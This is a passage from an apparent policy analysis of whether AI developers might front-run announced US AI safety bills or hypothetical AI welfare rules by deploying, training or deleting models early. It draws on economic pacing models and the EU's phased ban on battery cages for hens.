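| Publish a report when releasing a new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers | No later date given, so apparently when the bill becomes law | No |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Developers with over $50m in revenue and at least $1bn in AI spending over three years | One year after the bill becomes law | Yes |
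| Register before developing, releasing or operating a frontier model | The same developers | One year after the bill becomes law | Yes |
| Hire a licensed outside organisation to assess safety measures | Developers with over $5bn in revenue and at least $10bn in AI spending over three years | One year after the government licenses the first suitable organisation | Yes |

Officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, so the outside assessments would probably start 18 months or more after the bill passed.

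Only the release report requirement would give developers an exemption for releasing a model early. A company that released a model the day before the bill became law would not have to produce a report until it substantially modified the model, for example by making the weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds) available. This exemption is worth little because the leading developers already publish similar reports, and California has required them from large developers since January 2026.

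Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the new version as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If the law let existing models stay on the market without approval, AI developers would have the same reason to rush as e-cigarette makers did in 2016. But Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, so launching early might not avoid such a check.

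The government has also acted against models after their launch. In promoting a separate bill on emergency shutdowns, Rep. Lieu's office points out that the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. A developer therefore cannot assume that a launched model is safe from restriction.

Three members of the House outlined the SAFE AI Act in November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). They have since published a discussion draft, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the three proposals. The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Officials could also limit how fast a company's models improved, or how much computing power and other resources went into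 them.

Most of these measures would not start for 18 months. But the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, so a developer that rushed out a dangerous model during those 18 months might have to withdraw it. The bill would not override stronger state laws, and a state could act sooner.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a shorter, repeated delay in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A developer that put a model to use before the law took effect would avoid the wait for that model but not for its successors. A developer might also avoid the rule by training several slightly stronger models instead of a single much stronger one, but that would not be early deployment.

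### What a developer could do in 18 months

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) notes that the computing power ("compute") used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. If this continues, compute will double three times in 18 months:

compute at the end ÷ compute at the start = 2^(18 ÷ 6) = 8

A developer that finished a training run just before the SAFE AI Act's main measures began could use eight times as much compute as when the bill passed. If it needed six months to test and release the model before the measures began, it would have to finish training within a year of the bill passing, when it could use four times as much.

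This eightfold increase in compute would have happened even if nobody had proposed a rule. Front-running would be any further increase the developer made, for example by shifting chips from serving customers to research.

Gan's work gives a rough idea of how much that could add. It describes a "takeoff period" that starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. In this scenario, a developer uses 50 per cent of its compute for research on more capable models, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for customers. Research speed increases with the square root of compute, so quadrupling the compute doubles the speed.

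If the developer raised the research share from 50 to 75 per cent by taking compute from its customers, it would get through the takeoff period in 15.8 months, according to a formula in a companion paper by Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. It would save about two months but lose more than half of the compute that earns its revenue.

These numbers come from a scenario based partly on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not estimates for any real company. Judging by them, if developers are already working at nearly full speed, the length of the lead time matters more than any rush during it. The scenario's takeoff period happens to last as long as the SAFE AI Act's lead time, so if both began on the same day, most of the Act's measures would start just as the takeoff period ended.

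### Why developers might hurry

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies said that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. In Gan's companion paper, which models this problem, three competing labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months, whereas a common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch it to 69 months. The labs move faster when competing because each wants to arrive first and bears only part of the risk that its speed creates.

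A developer that expects everyone to slow down on a known date has a further reason to be ahead on that date. The strength of this reason depends on how the limit works. Suppose officials let every developer increase its training compute by 10 per cent a quarter. If one developer starts with 100 units and another with 80, after a year they could use about 146 and 117, and the leader would still be 25 per cent ahead. Developers would therefore have a reason to use as much compute as possible before the limit began, as factories do with emissions before a market in pollution permits opens. Officials could avoid this by setting the same absolute limit for everyone, or by basing each developer's limit on what it used before they announced the plan.

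Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026. Many of these commitments last for years. A company that must pay for chips even if it doesn't use them saves little by leaving them idle, so it has a strong reason to use them fully before a limit takes effect. The contracts give it less reason to speed up beyond its existing plans, because it already intended to use the chips.

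**Internal use before release.** A developer can use a new model to write code, design experiments and produce training data long before customers see it. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, developers would not have to file a release report for internal use, though large developers would have to send the government regular summaries of the risks. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal use, but probably only after the 18 months had passed.

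A developer might have to stop using an untested model once the tests became mandatory, but it could keep the code and ideas the model had produced, just as a company could keep what it had learned from personal data before the GDPR. Internal use is probably the strongest reason to hurry, because the benefit lasts and competitors and regulators may not notice the use. We can only guess whether any company would plan its research around a bill this way.

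### Why they might not

**Models go out of date quickly.** Suppose a model's revenue halves every six months as better models appear. The table shows how much compute would grow over different lead times, and how much of the lifetime revenue of a model launched at the start would remain at the end.

| Lead time | Growth in compute | Lifetime revenue still to come when the rule starts |
|---|---|---|
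| 60 days | 1.3 times | 80% |
| 90 days | 1.4 times | 71% |
| 6 months | 2 times | 50% |
| 1 year | 4 times | 25% |
| 18 months | 8 times | 13% |

A developer that launched a model as soon as the SAFE AI Act passed would have earned about seven eighths of the model's revenue before the main measures started, so an exemption could protect only the remaining eighth. Any rush to qualify for it should therefore come in the last few months before those measures started, as it did with Swedish cars.

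The best available evidence is that leading developers made no clear effort to release models before the EU's cut-off date in August 2025. A law that could block a release altogether would give them more reason to hurry.

**Compute is already scarce.** GovAI found that a shortage of computing power had delayed some model releases in Europe. A developer with no spare chips can speed up one project only by slowing another or serving fewer customers. In the decision rule, this raises H, the cost of hurrying. Ordering more chips may not help in time, since getting chips and building data centres both take months or years.

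**Many people at the companies want rules.** The Office of Rep. Whitesides reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a July statement on pacing. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. In September, Schiff wrote that he was glad the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation" (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

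This is weaker evidence against a rush than it may seem, because a company can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone and still race until the rule arrives if its leaders believe that slowing down alone would achieve little. Companies may also ask for weak rules. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that a leaked draft Anthropic had given to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to revise the draft after safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

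Developers seem unlikely to release products early just to qualify for an exemption. They have more reason to do as much internal research as they can before the limits take effect. But they would probably do most of that research anyway, so it would be hard to show that a coming rule had caused it.

### What models of AI pacing leave out

Economists have formally modeled how developers would behave under pacing rules, but the main models do not cover the time between a rule's announcement and its effective date.

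In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the regulator caps the monthly risk of catastrophe and allows at most a year of delay. A developer can meet both limits by doing only safety research at first. It then develops more capable models at the original pace, which takes a smaller share of its compute because its total compute has grown. In one version of the scenario, this cuts the chance of catastrophe during the takeoff period from 75 to 8 per cent.

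The plan depends on doing the safety research first. A developer that worked at full speed through an 18-month lead time would finish the takeoff period before the plan began. In Gan's calibration for the companion paper, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, so even a modest delay in starting the rule could matter a great deal if it overlapped those months.

The companion paper covers competition, but each lab in its model chooses one research share and keeps it throughout. A lab therefore cannot work harder before a rule and ease off afterwards, so the model cannot produce a rush. The 69-month estimate also assumes that the common rule applies from the start.

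An older model, by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, has a similar gap. Developers race towards a prize and can move faster by ignoring safety, at the risk of a setback that costs them everything. If the race is short and ignoring safety makes them s times as fast, developers as a group do better by being safe when

chance of a setback > 1 − 1/s

But safe behaviour spreads only when

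chance of a setback > 1 − 1/(3s)

If ignoring safety makes developers 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between the two thresholds, developers would all be better off being safe, but most cut corners anyway, so regulation would help. Han and colleagues represent regulation as a constant chance of catching unsafe developers in each round. Each developer either always plays safe, never plays safe or copies its rival's last move, so none can cut corners until a known date and then stop.

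To study front-running, a model would have to let developers change their behaviour before the known date when a rule takes effect, and specify how much of an early lead they could keep afterwards. A model without these features will overestimate the effect of an announced rule if developers rush to deploy, and underestimate it if they start complying early.

### What an AI welfare rule could restrict

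AI safety rules aim to protect people from AI, while AI welfare rules would protect any AI systems that have welfare, meaning that things can go well or badly from their own point of view. Researchers disagree about whether any current system has welfare.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, proposes a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. Jonathan Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, argues that rules should go beyond what current technology would justify and account for where it might credibly lead. He proposes licences for companies whose work carries even a small risk of creating a sentient system, one that can have good or bad experiences. Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, suggest voluntary principles for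 organisations, such as moving gradually towards systems that might be conscious.

Companies could deploy AI early to avoid some kinds of welfare rules but not others. No government has tried such rules on AI, so the table is conjecture.

| What the rule restricts | What a company could do first | What it might keep |
|---|---|---|
| Creating possibly sentient systems | Finish training a model | The model and its copies, if the rule exempts them |
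| Training methods that might cause suffering | Use them while they are legal | Whatever abilities the model gained |
| Deleting models | Delete old models | Freedom from a duty to preserve them |
| Abusive use | Use a model abusively for a little longer | Nothing of lasting value |

A moratorium like Metzinger's would give the strongest reason to hurry if it exempted existing systems, because nobody could legally build a competitor for decades. But most companies want capable AI rather than conscious AI, so they would have a reason to rush only if they thought the moratorium would stop them from building capable systems.

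The word "knowingly" could also lead companies to cut back on welfare research before such a moratorium, even if they did not build anything sooner. A company that studied whether its models might be conscious could bring its own research under the ban, while one that never looked could deny knowing of any risk. This would be less of a problem under Birch's licences if officials, rather than the companies, judged which work was risky.

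Birch's principle would also leave fewer existing systems to exempt, because lawmakers would act before companies had built many of them. But discussing a rule early does not help if lawmakers then take years to adopt it, because companies would have more time to deploy systems first.

A company could easily get ahead of a ban on harmful training methods by finishing training before the ban took effect and keeping the model. Lawmakers could prevent this by also restricting models already trained with those methods, as US regulators did when they ordered Everalbum to delete its face recognition models. This rule would be much harsher if it applied to models that were legal when companies made them.

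A rule against deleting models could have the worst effect, because companies might delete the models it was meant to protect before it took effect, much as some North Carolina landowners cut old pines before woodpeckers arrived. How many models companies deleted would depend on the cost of keeping them. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes, which costs roughly $50 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. Few companies would rush to delete a model to save that much. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Keeping an old model running would cost far more than storing it, so a rule that required this would give companies a much stronger reason to delete models beforehand.

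Limits on abusive use are the least likely to cause a rush. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, effective 12 November. Users had five weeks' notice, but they would have gained nothing lasting by abusing a model during that time. The ban does not cover research, so scientists had no reason to hurry their experiments.

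### How likely a welfare rule seems

Companies will not rush ahead of a rule they do not expect. Suppose complying with a welfare rule would cost a developer $1 billion, and the developer sees a 1 per cent chance of the rule and an 80 per cent chance of being exempt from it if it acts early. Acting early would save the developer an expected $8 million, which is small compared with what leading developers spend on training a major model.

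Such rules also face organised resistance. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies legal personhood to AI, and Utah followed in 2024. These laws suggest that some legislatures would be hard to persuade to adopt welfare rules. They do not prevent such rules, since US states ban cruelty to animals without treating animals as legal persons.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot reported in December 2026 that he called protecting their welfare "very dangerous". He thinks that models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. If lawmakers accept this argument, they may see AI welfare rules as a threat to AI safety, which would make such rules even less likely.

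For now, companies have little reason to rush to deploy AI before a welfare law. That could change if evidence of AI sentience became much stronger, because the public and lawmakers might then demand one at short notice.

### Hen cages in the European Union

The closest precedent for an AI welfare rule is probably the EU's ban on battery cages for laying hens, because it applied to new cages nine years before existing ones. The law, adopted in July 1999, banned the installation of new battery cages from January 2003 and the use of all battery cages from January 2012. Between those dates, existing cages had to provide at least 550 square centimetres per hen, slightly less than an A4 sheet of paper. Farmers could still use larger "enriched" cages with a nest and perches, or keep hens without cages.

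Farmers therefore had about three and a half years to install new battery cages, which they could then use until 2012. For example, a farmer whose cages would wear out in 2006 could wait until then, but would have to replace them with enriched cages or a cage-free barn. Buying new battery cages in late 2002 would mean scrapping the old ones about four years early, but the farmer could then use the cheaper battery cages for nine years.

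The fixed end date made this less attractive. If new cages would normally last 15 years, the farmer would lose six years of use. The farmer also had to give each hen more space from 2003. Earlier EU law had required 450 square centimetres per hen, and a cage that legally held 11 hens under that rule could hold only nine afterwards.

It is unclear whether farmers built ahead of the rules. There seems to be no published count of the cages they installed each year, and the number of hens would not show whether they did, because a farmer who replaced old cages early might keep the same number of birds. The EU later required countries to register egg farms, but the registration numbers show how a farm keeps its hens but not when it bought the cages.

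Cage manufacturers' sales records could provide a better answer. A German regulation adopted in 2001 was due to ban battery cages from 2007, though the government later postponed the ban. A German farmer who bought cages in 2002 could therefore expect to use them for only about four years, compared with nine in countries that followed the EU timetable. If farmers were hurrying to qualify, sales in 2002 should have risen more in those countries than in Germany.

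The evidence that farmers complied late is much better. When the full ban began in January 2012, tens of millions of hens were still in illegal cages, and the European Commission started proceedings against 13 countries. These farmers had known the date for more than 12 years. Some may have found the new systems too expensive, and others may have expected weak enforcement. AI developers similarly published training-data summaries months late.

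A new hen house and a new AI model both require a large investment before they earn anything. But a cage yields about the same number of eggs each year for many years, whereas a model may lose most of its commercial value within months. The exemption should therefore be worth less to an AI developer than to an egg farmer, relative to the original investment.

Copying matters more for welfare. A farmer who installed cages for 50,000 hens in 2002 could not use the exemption to keep 100,000 hens in battery cages in 2004. But a developer that had finished one model could run many more copies of it after a ban on creating new models. If the model could suffer, the amount of suffering could keep growing without anyone breaking the ban.

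To work like the limit on cages, a rule that exempted existing models would therefore need to limit how many copies a company could run, or for how long. Inspectors can count cages by walking through a building, but to count copies of a model they would need access to the company's computing records. The number of copies may also be the wrong measure, since nobody knows whether ten copies of a sentient model would be ten subjects or one.
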